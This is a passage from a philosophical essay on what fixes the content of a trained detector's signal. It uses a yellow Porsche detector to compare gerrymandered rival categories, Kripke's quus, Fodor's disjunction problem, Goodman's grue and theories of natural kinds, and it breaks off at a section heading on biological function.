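# Whether a Detector's Training Can Select One Category over a Gerrymandered Rival

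## A yellow Porsche detector and the categories that fit its training

A detector is a system, living or built, that gives a signal for some inputs and not for others. Smoke alarms are detectors, and so are the cells in a frog's eye that respond to small moving specks, pigeons that peck at one picture and ignore another, and neural networks that sort photographs. People usually describe a detector by what its signal means, such as smoke for an alarm or a stop sign ahead for a network. This meaning is the signal's content, and it determines when the signal is correct and when it is an error. When steam sets off a smoke alarm, the signal is an error because it means "smoke", but it would be correct if it meant "smoke or steam".

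Philosophers of mind and language have argued since the 1980s about what gives a signal one content and not another, and the question has also come up in biology, psychology and computer science. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) put it to researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, asking what makes an internal state of a network represent cats, and not dogs or things shaped like cats. They distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that carries the content, from the content itself, which is some condition outside the system. Someone could know everything about the vehicle, including every connection weight, and still not know what it represents.

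A set of training cases always fits more than one category. This is a problem for the obvious view that a trained detector's signal means whatever the trainer trained it on.

### Ten training vehicles and six new ones

Suppose a trainer shows a detector ten vehicles. Four are yellow Porsches, and the others are a red Porsche, a black Porsche, a yellow van, a yellow bus, a white saloon and a green lorry. The trainer adjusts the detector after every mistake until it fires at the four yellow Porsches and not at the other six. Most people would call the result a yellow Porsche detector. Let F be the target category, yellow Porsches.

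Let T be the set of ten training vehicles. A thing belongs to another category, G, if it is a yellow Porsche or is not in T. In symbols, G(x) holds if and only if F(x) or x ∉ T. A vehicle in T therefore belongs to G exactly when it is a yellow Porsche, while everything outside T belongs to G, including a red Porsche in another town, a bus and the Moon. G is a rival to F because it fits the ten verdicts equally well. It is also gerrymandered, meaning that its members have nothing in common beyond a contrived definition.

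The set of things a category applies to is its extension, and categories with the same extension are coextensive. Categories can be coextensive over a narrower or wider range of cases. F and G are coextensive only on the training cases, since a red Porsche from outside the ten belongs to G and not to F. Creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys, a stock example in philosophy, are coextensive in the actual world because every animal that has one organ has the other. Further training on real animals could not separate these two categories, though an imaginary animal with a heart and no kidneys would. Triangular figures and trilateral figures are coextensive in every possible situation, since a closed figure with three straight sides must have three angles. Any error a triangle detector made under one description would also be an error under the other, so counting errors could not reveal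 any difference there may be between meaning "triangular" and meaning "trilateral".

If the trainer had marked the yellow van "yes" by mistake, F and "yellow Porsche or that van" would be nearly coextensive on the training cases, disagreeing only about the van. The gerrymandered category would then fit the labels perfectly, and F would not.

After training, six new vehicles pass the detector. It fires at a yellow Porsche and a yellow taxi, but not at a red Porsche, a blue saloon, a white van or a black motorcycle. A firing is an error if the vehicle is outside the category that the signal means, and a silence is an error if the vehicle is inside it. The table gives the number of errors for F, G and a third candidate, the response category, which is the category of whatever the detector responds to.

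| New vehicle | Detector | Correct if the signal means F | Correct if it means G | Correct if it means the response category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Porsche | fires | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow taxi | fires | no | yes | yes |
| Red Porsche | silent | yes | no | yes |
| Blue saloon | silent | yes | no | yes |
| White van | silent | yes | no | yes |
| Black motorcycle | silent | yes | no | yes |
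| Errors | | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The detector's behaviour is the same in all three columns. Only the content varies, and with it the number of errors.

There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort sixteen vehicles into "yes" and "no". The trainer's ten verdicts rule out all but one in 1,024 of these, which leaves 2^6 = 64, one for each way of sorting the six new vehicles. All 64 agree with every verdict, so the verdicts do not determine how to sort the new vehicles. The detector's responses to the new vehicles contain no errors on one of the 64 sortings, one error on six, two on fifteen, three on twenty, four on fifteen, five on six, and six on one. F is one of the six sortings that give a single error, and G is one of the fifteen that give four. The average is three errors, and it would be three whatever the detector did, because each sorting that makes a given response correct can be paired with one that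 differs only at that vehicle and makes the response wrong. So unless some of the 64 are better candidates than others for what the signal means, the detector has done neither well nor badly with the new vehicles.

Further training rules out some rivals to F but leaves others. If the trainer adds the taxi to the training cases with the label "no", this excludes G as first defined, because the taxi was not among the original ten and so belonged to G. It also reduces the number of open sortings from 64 to 32. But the category "yellow Porsche or not among the eleven training cases" fits the enlarged record, and a corresponding category would fit after a twelfth case. If the trainer worked through every object in the world, F and the last of these categories would be coextensive in the actual world, but they would still differ over a car that Porsche might have built and never did.

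G is contrived, but nothing in the ten verdicts counts against a category for being contrived. Anyone who rejects G on that ground is relying on a further principle and must explain why contrivance bears on what a signal means. Even then, the principle would not rule out every rival to F. "Yellow sports car" is an ordinary category, and it agrees with F on all ten training vehicles and all six new ones, so distinguishing the two would require a case such as a yellow Ferrari.

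### Plus, quus and the appeal to dispositions

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. If the detector's dispositions, rather than its training record, determine what its signal means, they rule out both G and F. The detector is disposed to ignore red Porsches, which rules out G, and to fire at yellow taxis, which rules out F. That leaves the response category, which contains whatever sets the detector off. If the signal means that category, the detector can never fire in error.

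Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe this situation with an imaginary neural network, StopSignDetector, whose red light is meant to blink at photographs of stop signs. The light blinks in response to some structural property of photographs, which they call S and which is probably too complicated for any human to grasp. We know from the training only that most of the positive training photographs have S and most of the negative ones lack it. If someone doctors a photograph of a stop sign so that the light stays off, engineers would call this a misclassification. Cappelen and Dever point out that this is correct only if the network really is a stop sign detector. If it is an S detector, it has made no mistake. In another of their examples, a bank's program is first trained to pick out loans that will end in default, then retrained on how much money its verdicts cost.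 The retrained program may make more errors than before if it is judged as a default detector, but not necessarily if it is judged as a detector of costly defaults.

The classic argument against reading meaning off dispositions uses arithmetic in place of cars. It comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Faced with "68 + 57", the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5. In the past, the sceptic suggests, the person used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

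x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The past sums correspond to the training vehicles, and 68 + 57 is a new case. Kripke grants that the suggestion that the person meant quus is "absolutely wild". It is not contradictory, though, so some fact about the person ought to make it false.

One reply to the sceptic is that the person was following a general instruction learned at school, not merely imitating a list of examples. But the instruction consists of words or thoughts, and the sceptic can give those a deviant reading too. If the instruction says to count out two heaps together, perhaps "count" has always meant something that differs from counting when the heaps are large. The dispositional reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 and not 5 even before meeting the question, and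 that meaning plus consists in having that disposition.

Kripke makes two objections to this, which Boghossian (1989) explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate. The first is that dispositions, unlike meaning, are finite. If someone means horse by "horse", the word applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri, to horses in Imperial Armenia, and so on without end. But people have limited lifetimes and capacities, and some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, let alone add. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers the person has any disposition to add, and differs only beyond them. The same move kept G compatible with the eleventh and twelfth training cases, though there it was used against a record instead of dispositions.

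Kripke's other objection is that a disposition determines what someone will do, but not what it would be correct to do. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and nothing else, however the speaker uses it. Boghossian turns this into a test for theories of meaning. We must be able to work out which uses of a word are correct from whatever fact is supposed to give the word its meaning. A bare disposition seems to fail this test, since people can be disposed to use words wrongly, though Boghossian adds that whether every dispositional theory fails is a more complicated matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists systematic error as a separate difficulty. A child who always forgets to carry has a stable disposition to give wrong sums, but a simple dispositional theory implies that the child means some other function by "plus" and gets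 every sum right.

The point about finitude probably loses some of its force when applied to a detector. A camera with a fixed number of pixels can produce only finitely many different images, and a working network gives a definite response to each of them, including images of vehicles that no one will ever build, so nothing corresponds to numbers too large to add. The point about error still applies fully. If a detector's dispositions fix its content, then one that fires at yellow taxis every time is always right, like the child who forgets to carry.

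### The disjunction problem

Philosophers who try to explain content by causes ran into the same difficulty. They start from the idea that a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the resulting puzzle its best-known form in a 1984 paper. Suppose that dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and that on a dark evening a fox causes it too. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But foxes at dusk also cause the state, so one could equally say that it means "dog or fox" and that the person was right. This is called the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement or category built with "or". It seems that one can always turn an apparent error into a correct signal by using "or" to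 add its cause to the content.

Causes alone cannot account for error because they support only what philosophers call natural meaning, which cannot be false. In this sense, smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spots means measles. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, and so can a thought. If we take ordinary talk about detectors at face value, the signal of a yellow Porsche detector can also be false, as when the detector fires at a taxi.

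Even when a yellow Porsche makes the detector fire, it always does so through some pattern on the camera's sensor, so the signal could mean the pattern instead of the car. If it does, firing at a taxi that produces the same pattern is not an error. Similarly, a brain state that seems to mean "dog" could instead mean the dog's image on the retina, and it can also be caused by drugs, electrodes, or being asked what kind of animal Fido is. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the argument to recent work that compares the internal states of large neural networks and finds them becoming more alike. Such comparisons measure how internal states vary with inputs, and they can show that two networks organise their inputs in similar ways. Landau and Keren argue that they cannot explain why a state has one content and not another, or separate correct representation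 from error and noise.

The disjunction problem and the problem about G are closely related, but their disjunctive categories are rivals to F for different reasons. "Yellow Porsche or yellow taxi" is a rival because of what the detector does, while G is a rival because of what the training left out, and remains one even though the detector does not behave at all as a good G detector would. An answer to the question this section began with has to give a reason for preferring F both to a category that fits the training but not the behaviour, such as G, and to one that fits both, such as "yellow Porsche or yellow taxi".

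A common proposal is to count only what the system does when conditions are good. Suppose the taxi went past at dusk, and the detector would have ignored it in full daylight. Then the daylight responses determine the content, the response at dusk is an error, and F is again a candidate. Defenders of dispositions argue for "plus" in the same way. They count only how the speaker would answer under ideal conditions, with a memory large enough for any number and no slips of attention.

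In the arithmetical case the idealisation has to be enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* rejects it as an answer to the objection from finitude, arguing that dispositions beyond a speaker's real capacities don't exist, not merely that nobody knows what they are. One could stipulate that the idealised speaker goes on giving sums, but that would be choosing the idealisation with plus already in mind, and one chosen with quus in mind would produce a speaker who answers 5.

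Daylight is a more modest idealisation than an unlimited memory, but it raises a similar worry. If daylight counts as ideal because the detector then fires at yellow Porsches and nothing else, we have already assumed that the signal means F. If the signal meant G, daylight would be a terrible condition, because the detector would miss five out of six new vehicles, now including the taxi. The ideal conditions for G would be whatever conditions made it fire at everything unfamiliar. "Ideal" therefore has to be defined without mentioning the content, for example as so many lux, ten metres and nothing in the way. But that definition needs some other justification (why ten metres and not forty?), and it does not guarantee the desired result. If the detector still fires at the taxi in good light at ten metres, the theory implies that its signal means "yellow Porsche or yellow taxi", or perhaps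 something broader that covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that someone who takes foxes for dogs even in good light may have no representation of dogs at all, only one of canids.

Fodor had two further objections, which apply even if the conditions filter out every unwanted cause. First, if only dogs cause the state in good light, its content might be dog, but it might equally be dog-in-good-light. Second, even if the state means dog when the light is good, that doesn't explain why it still means dog in the dark, when foxes cause it too. Fodor later proposed to identify the cause that fixes the content by asking which causal links depend on which others. No solution has won general agreement, and there is a recurring suspicion that each one relies on some notion of meaning to explain meaning.

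### Meaning, behaviour and evidence

Discussions of trained detectors easily run together what the signal means, what the detector will do next, and how anyone could find out either.

The detector will respond to the six new vehicles in exactly one of 64 possible ways. Which one depends on its construction and the state in which training left it, not on a theory of content. The training cases alone do not settle it, since Cappelen and Dever note that two systems trained on the same data can classify new cases differently when their training includes an element of chance. It may well be that no detector anyone would actually build would learn from these ten vehicles to fire at everything it had not seen before. But that would not show that the signal fails to mean G unless some principle connects how a detector behaves with what its signal means. The simplest such principle, that the signal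 means whatever the detector responds to, makes it impossible for the detector to be wrong.

Inferring the detector's behavior from what its signal means is no easier. Even if the signal means F, we can't conclude whether the detector will fire at the next taxi. A detector whose signal means yellow Porsche could still fire at taxis regularly, though it would be a poor detector.

Kripke's sceptic grants that the person who adds may have perfect memory and complete access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, but still asks which of those facts makes it the case that "plus" meant plus. On the usual reading of the argument, then, more evidence would not settle what a signal means. Someone could test the yellow Porsche detector on every vehicle on Earth and trace every wire in it. They would then know precisely what it does, but the choice between F and the response category would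 be as open as before.

We can find out how the detector responds to a taxi by showing it one. Without that test, we have to predict its response from the vehicles it has already seen. A perfect record on ten vehicles fits the prediction that the detector will keep picking out yellow Porsches, but it fits equally well the prediction that it will fire at everything new. Preferring one prediction means holding that some categories are better than others for generalising from old cases to new ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this issue with the word "grue", for things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards.

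## Grue emeralds and jade: choosing by natural kinds

Goodman introduced "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Grue things need not change colour, though the usual gloss, "green before a certain time and blue afterwards", suggests that they do. Let t be some future time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue and may stay green for ever. A blue sapphire that lies underground until after t is also grue, but a green emerald lying next to it is not.

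Suppose a gemologist has examined hundreds of emeralds before t and recorded each as green. Each was also grue, so the records seem to support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses make different predictions about the first emerald dug up after t, which will be blue if it is grue. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. Anyone can invent similar words to fit other predictions, and unless something disqualifies those words, the records give no reason to expect one colour over another.

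Write E for the set of things examined before t and, as before, T for the set of ten training vehicles. The two contrived categories then have nearly the same form:

grue(x) if and only if (x ∈ E and x is green) or (x ∉ E and x is blue)

G(x) if and only if (x ∈ T and x is a yellow Porsche) or x ∉ T

Grue and G each match an ordinary category inside the sample. Outside it, grue covers blue things and G covers everything. The gemologist saw only green stones, whereas the trainer also showed the detector six vehicles marked "no". This makes no difference, because G excludes those six, as F does.

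After t, the gemologist can test "all emeralds are grue" by digging up an emerald and looking at it. If it is green, the hypothesis is false, though a similar one with a later date survives. But showing the detector a new taxi reveals only whether it fires, and whether firing is correct depends on the disputed content. Goodman's riddle is about which predictions the evidence supports, so a solution to it needs a further step to bear on what a signal means.

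### A language in which "green" needs an "or"

An obvious complaint about grue is that its definition mentions a particular time. Rudolf Carnap, writing in 1947, wanted to restrict induction to purely qualitative categories, whose definitions name no place or time. Goodman answered by defining a second word, "bleen", which applies to things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" and met our colour words later would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". For them, the definition of "green" would mention a time, and "grue" would need no definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties, so no test based on the form of definitions can tell green from grue.

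Something similar is true of G. Since everything outside T belongs to G, nobody could work out from G and T alone which of those things are yellow Porsches. But let H be the category of things that are yellow Porsches or are in T. Then

G(x) and H(x) = (F(x) or x ∉ T) and (F(x) or x ∈ T) = F(x).

In a language with single words for G and H, G is simple and "yellow Porsche" is a compound expression. Anyone who rejects G as too complicated has to explain why we should measure complexity in our vocabulary rather than in that one.

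Measuring complexity by the length of a computer program does not quite remove the difficulty, because length depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same task differ in length by at most a constant c, which is roughly the length of a translator between the languages. This constant is small compared with a huge body of data, but it may outweigh everything else when there are only ten verdicts. A programmer could also design a language in which G takes one symbol. Neural networks do tend to learn simple patterns, but that is only evidence about how they will respond to new cases.

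### Entrenchment

Goodman accepted the symmetry and distinguished the two words by their history. People have often used "green", or words that in fact apply to the same things, to reason from examined cases to unexamined ones, and they have hardly ever used "grue" this way. Goodman called "green" better entrenched. Under his rule, a hypothesis is projectible, meaning that we may extend it to new cases, if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some instances still to examine, and if better-entrenched hypotheses override all those that conflict with it. If two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records and equally entrenched terms, neither is projectible. A new term can inherit entrenchment from an older one, so the rule allows some scientific innovation.

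"Yellow" and "Porsche" have long records and G has none, so the rule favours F over G. It probably doesn't clearly settle the choice between "yellow Porsche" and "yellow sports car". More worryingly, the record belongs to people, not to the detector. If a community of grue-speakers built an identical device and trained it on the same ten vehicles, its signal might differ in content just because its makers talk differently. Some philosophers could accept that for a manufactured device, but it is much harder to accept for the cells in a frog's eye, which were responding to small moving specks long before anybody had a word for "fly".

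Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that Goodman's own solution, entrenchment, has had surprisingly little attention, and connects it with Kripke's puzzle about "plus". Entrenchment is a fact about which categories people have favoured. Goodman did not try to show that favouring them was right in any further sense, and thought no such justification was possible. An account of content on which a detector could be wrong regardless of its makers' linguistic habits therefore needs a basis other than entrenchment.

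### Quine's similarity and Lewis's naturalness

In another of Goodman's examples, the fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that other pieces do, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men are. Pieces of copper share a structure that explains why they conduct, whereas being in the same room doesn't explain why a man is a third son. Copper is a natural kind, a category whose members share properties for an underlying reason, so findings about some members carry over to others.

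The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Khalidi (2013) explains in *Naturalizing Kinds* that, for Mill, a natural classification groups things that have many properties in common. Mill objected to Linnaeus's sorting of plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, because plants with the same number seldom have much else in common. The shared properties must also be independent of one another, since otherwise a single property could logically entail a long list of others. G fails this test badly. It contains buses and the Moon, and their both being G gives us no reason to expect that what we learn about the Moon is true of buses.

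The philosopher W. V. Quine approached kinds through similarity. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, after being rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some built-in sense of similarity, every new stimulus would be equally like the old ones and no habit could form. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine attributes this sense to natural selection, at least insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough to give us successful expectations. Science later revises it, as when chemists compare molecules and biologists compare ancestry or genes.

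Quine's point explains why nobody expects a camera-based detector to fire at everything it has not seen. The detector has its own similarity spacing, on which a new red Porsche is close to the old one. But the obvious way to find this spacing is to read it off the detector's responses, much as Quine did for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Willard van Orman Quine* defines a stimulus as more similar to B than to C if it evokes the response conditioned to things like B and not the one conditioned to things like C. By that standard, a yellow taxi resembles the yellow Porsches because the detector fires at it. The resulting category is the response category, so the detector again cannot be wrong.

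We could use a different spacing as the standard, but yellow ranks high on the human spacing and low on the scientific one. Quine wrote that "Color is king in our innate quality space" but that it counts for little in the universe at large, and *Simple Colours* (2009) reports that most philosophers would agree with the second claim. We also can't assume that a network's spacing matches ours. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) weighs evidence for and against that assumption and concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people use and some that they don't.

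David Lewis, another American philosopher, proposed a ranking of properties that does not depend on any creature's sense of similarity. For every set of things, however miscellaneous, there is a property of belonging to it. Lewis held that a small minority of properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that physics aims to discover them. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how long their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This ranking breaks Goodman's symmetry because, although we can define green from grue as easily as grue from green, grue takes a longer definition in physical terms. That definition has to cover green, blue and being examined before t, whereas a definition of green has to cover only green. Grue-speakers would find the same thing, provided that the world and not their language determines which properties are perfectly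 natural, as Lewis believed.

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), Lewis brought naturalness into the theory of content. What people say and do never settles what they mean, because some deviant interpretation always fits. The correct interpretation is the one that best combines fit with naturalness. Addition is more natural than quus, so the person in Kripke's puzzle meant addition. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism, as if natural properties attracted our words. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Against Magnetism* (2014) denies that Lewis held it as a theory of what words mean. On this view, fit is only one consideration, so a signal can mean a natural category even if the detector makes some errors.

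### Water, jade and the qua problem

Hilary Putnam's account of words like "water", in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), starts from samples, so it is easy to apply to a trained detector. English speakers in 1750 knew nothing about hydrogen. They used "water" for the stuff in lakes and rivers, and on Putnam's account the word applied to anything that was the same liquid as most of those samples. Chemists later discovered that being the same liquid requires being H₂O. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. A visitor from the England of 1750 would have wrongly called it water and might never have discovered the mistake.

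Dispositions can't explain why the visitor is wrong to call XYZ "water", because the visitor is disposed to call it that every time, in any light and at any distance. If the positive training cases play the part of Putnam's samples, then a detector's signal means the kind that most of them share, and firing at a perfect imitation is an error. Because only most of the cases need to share the kind, a few bad labels don't change what the signal means. If a trainer marks fifty lumps of gold and one lump of fool's gold "yes", the signal still means gold, although "gold or that lump" fits the labels better.

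Putnam raised the case of jade, a name shared by two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Both are tough, often green, and good for carving. Suppose a trainer who knows no mineralogy marks thirty nephrite carvings and twenty jadeite ones "yes", and marks pieces of glass and serpentine "no". If the signal means the kind that most of the positive samples belong to, it means nephrite, and twenty of the trainer's labels were mistakes. A broader kind such as silicate mineral covers all fifty carvings, but it also covers the serpentine. Most people would say the signal means "jadeite or nephrite", and Putnam likewise held that "jade" applies to both minerals.

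Jade is either jadeite or nephrite, so the content "jade" has the same form as "dog or fox". Forbidding contents with an "or" in them therefore cannot solve the disjunction problem, unless we accept that nobody has ever detected jade. We also cannot generalise freely from samples of jade. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that if all the samples tested so far were jadeite, the results would not support conclusions about jade in general, because they would provide no evidence about nephrite.

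The history of jade raises a further problem for Putnam. According to Joseph LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), the Chinese had carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite arrived in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. They noticed that it was a different material but came to count it as jade anyway. If samples fix the kind, the old nephrite samples should have excluded jadeite, just as samples of H₂O exclude XYZ. LaPorte concludes that earlier use had left open whether jadeite was jade, and that later speakers decided it. A detector's training could leave its content open in the same way.

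Even a pure sample belongs to many kinds at once. A glass of water is a sample of water, of liquid and of hydrogen compounds. A tiger is also a cat, a mammal and an animal. Someone who names a sample therefore has to name it as a member of one kind and not another. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss this in *Language and Reality* (1987) as the qua problem, from the Latin for "as".

A trainer can rule out more candidates than someone who only points, because a trainer also supplies negative cases. The red Porsche marked "no" rules out "Porsche", and the yellow van rules out "yellow thing" and "vehicle". But "yellow car" and "yellow sports car" fit all ten verdicts, and if the four yellow Porsches were all 911s, so does "yellow 911". The pattern on the camera's sensor also remains a candidate, since no negative case could show the detector a yellow Porsche without producing such a pattern.

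Devitt and Sterelny reply that the person who introduces a name has a general description in mind, such as "animal", which narrows the candidates. This may work for people, although the same problem arises for the content of the description. The detector has no description in mind. One could stipulate instead that the signal means the narrowest kind the samples share, but that favours "yellow 911" over "yellow Porsche", and any accidental likeness among the samples would narrow the meaning further. Choosing the most natural of the shared kinds would again rely on Lewis's ranking.

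### Are Porsches a kind?

According to essentialism, a strict view that Khalidi rejects, the members of a natural kind must have certain intrinsic microphysical properties, and have them necessarily. Gold might meet this standard, but cars and road signs certainly don't, and it is doubtful that biological species do. If detectors could represent only natural kinds in this sense, there would be no stop sign detectors.

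Richard Boyd's theory counts more categories as natural kinds. Boyd treated many kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Members of a species resemble one another because they interbreed, share ancestors and develop in similar ways. No single property in the cluster is essential, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and there can be borderline cases. A kind can also move away from its original definition, as in Khalidi's example of the vertebrates. Biologists introduced the category for animals with a spinal column, later came to think that common descent mattered more, and now include some animals that have no vertebrae. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that there are "extremely good reasons" to treat many property clusters and social kinds on the model of natural kinds.

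Ruth Millikan's kinds include artefacts for a related reason. Members of what she calls a historical kind are alike because people or natural processes copied them from one another or from a common model. One of her examples is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Someone who learns how to change the oil in one Valiant has learned something about the others, because the same factories built them to the same plans.

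Stop signs meet these standards very well. Road authorities copy a standard design, so an octagonal shape, a red face, a place at a junction and a legal requirement to stop all go together, and seeing a few of these properties is good evidence for the rest. Porsches also do well, because the firm's designs and factories explain why they have so much in common. Yellow Porsches do less well, because the category is just the overlap of a fairly good kind with a colour. The designs and factories connect yellow paint to Porsches no more closely than black paint. Almost everything we can learn about one yellow Porsche and apply to the next also applies to red Porsches or to yellow things in general.

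Goodman would have objected to the word "natural" here. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, endorses Goodman's preference for "relevant kinds", partly because "natural" is a poor description of musical works, psychological experiments and types of machinery. Hacking also denies that there is any class of natural kinds useful enough to deserve the name. Porsches can easily count as a relevant kind, and perhaps yellow Porsches can too. But a kind is relevant to somebody's inquiry or purpose, so a defender of the theory has to say whose purposes count for a detector.

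### Trading naturalness against fit

To choose F over its rivals, an account based on natural kinds needs a ranking of categories by naturalness that does not depend on our language, and a rule for weighing a category's rank against its fit with the training. It must also explain why the ranking bears on what this particular detector's signal means, and allow for detectors whose signals mean something unnatural.

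The table compares six categories on the original ten training vehicles and the detector's responses to the six new ones.

| Category | Training verdicts it contradicts | Errors among the six new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow Porsche | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow car | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow thing | 2 | 0 |
| Porsche | 2 | 2 |
| Car | 3 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 4 |

One simple trading rule gives each category C a cost:

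cost(C) = d(C) + λu(C)

Here d(C) is the number of training verdicts that C contradicts, u(C) measures how unnatural C is, and λ sets how many contradicted verdicts count as much as one unit of unnaturalness. The signal means the category with the lowest d(C) + λu(C). When λ is zero, every category that fits the training, including G, ties for the lowest total. When λ is very large, the signal means something highly natural regardless of the training. Lewis's proposal requires a value of λ between these extremes but does not specify one.

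For some purposes the exact number doesn't matter. When the trainer mislabels the yellow van, F still beats "yellow Porsche or that van" as long as mentioning one particular van adds more than 1 to the penalty. If the trainer marks a hundred different yellow vans "yes", a short phrase covers them all, and "yellow Porsche or yellow van" easily beats F. This seems right, because one stray label looks like a mistake, but a hundred consistent ones suggest that the trainer is teaching a different category.

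"Yellow car" is a harder case. It ties with F on the training, so the more natural of the two wins for any λ above zero, but the tests of naturalness probably disagree. Mill's and Boyd's tests favour F because Porsches have more in common than cars do. Lewis's test probably favours "yellow car", because a definition of "Porsche" presumably has to include a definition of "car" and add something about a manufacturer. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, identifies the naturalness of a kind with its degree of projectibility and nothing more. That makes naturalness a matter of degree, as the rule requires, but the comparison is still difficult because we can project more findings from one yellow Porsche to the next than from one yellow car to the next, while a finding about yellow cars covers many more vehicles.

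If the theory selects "yellow car", the detector was correct to fire at the taxi. That may be acceptable, since the trainer never showed it a taxi. But suppose the trainer now adds the taxi to the training cases with the label "no" and adjusts the detector until it stays silent. "Yellow car" now contradicts one label, but if λ is large enough, its greater naturalness outweighs that mismatch. The signal then still means "yellow car", the trainer's label was wrong, and the detector makes an error each time it ignores a taxi, as it was trained to do. The theory would have misdescribed a working yellow Porsche detector as a faulty detector of something more natural. A smaller λ avoids this but gives less protection against bad labels, and one value may not suit every detector.

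### Objections to naturalness, and some replies

If a category's naturalness is measured by how short its definition is in the terms of physics, everyday categories can rank as very unnatural. A definition of "Porsche" in terms of mass and charge, for example, would be astronomically long, if one exists at all. Robert Williams argued in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007) that when definitions are this long, an absurd interpretation of our language can rank above the sensible one because its terms happen to have shorter definitions.

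The usual remedy is to start with the categories of the special sciences, as Khalidi and Boyd do. But these categories vary with the inquiry. Khalidi cites Mill's example of fossils, which a zoologist sorts into families and a geologist sorts by period. Defenders can reply that the categories depend on a purpose, not on a language. Once the geologist asks how old a layer of rock is, the facts determine which way of sorting fossils helps answer the question, whatever words the geologist uses. The categories therefore seem independent enough for geology, where the inquirer supplies the question.

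A detector does not specify its own purpose, so somebody or something else has to supply it. Widening the notion of a kind to suit every purpose also creates a problem, because the notion might then exclude almost nothing. Magnus discusses this danger in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* under the heading "The menace of triviality".

Even if everyone accepted one ranking of categories by naturalness, it would not follow that a signal means the more natural of two categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* separates the question of what natural kinds are from the question of how words for them refer, and notes that answering either does not determine the answer to the other. Lewis's reasons for favoring more natural contents concern the interpretation of people. We try to attribute beliefs and desires that it would be reasonable to have, and someone who expected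 emeralds to be grue would be unreasonable. That gives naturalness a role in the theory of thought, but the reasoning does not carry over to a smoke alarm, which has no beliefs.

A causal reason applies better to detectors. Yellow Porsches share a shape and colour, which affect the camera in similar ways, so training can adjust the detector to respond to them. The members of G share no effect on the camera that other things lack. Being G therefore cannot explain why the detector fires at anything, while being a yellow Porsche can, at least in part. This is a good argument against G but a poor one for choosing F over the pattern on the sensor, which explains the firing more directly and in more cases, including the taxi.

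Some object that people can obviously mean unnatural things. Goodman meant grue by "grue", and so does anyone who has followed the definition. Defenders reply that naturalness only helps to choose among the interpretations that a word's use leaves open, and that an explicit definition leaves very few. But a detector can lack a definition and still have a content that ranks low in naturalness. An engineer could store the serial numbers of ten vehicles in a gate and wire it to sound an alarm at any vehicle not on the list. The alarm plainly means "not on the list", even though the vehicles that set it off have nothing else in common.

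The immune system contains something similar. T cells, a type of white blood cell, mature in the thymus, a small organ in the chest, where most of those that bind strongly to the body's own molecules die. The surviving cells can respond to a virus or a transplanted kidney, which have little in common except that neither was present during this process. If a T cell's response has content, "foreign" is a reasonable candidate, and it means nearly the same as "not among the training cases". No ranking by naturalness would put that category near the top. The reason to favor it is that bodies with such cells survive infections. Manolo Martínez combines this kind of consideration with natural kinds by using Boyd's property clusters within a theory of what signals are for.

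## The frog and the fly: choosing by biological function

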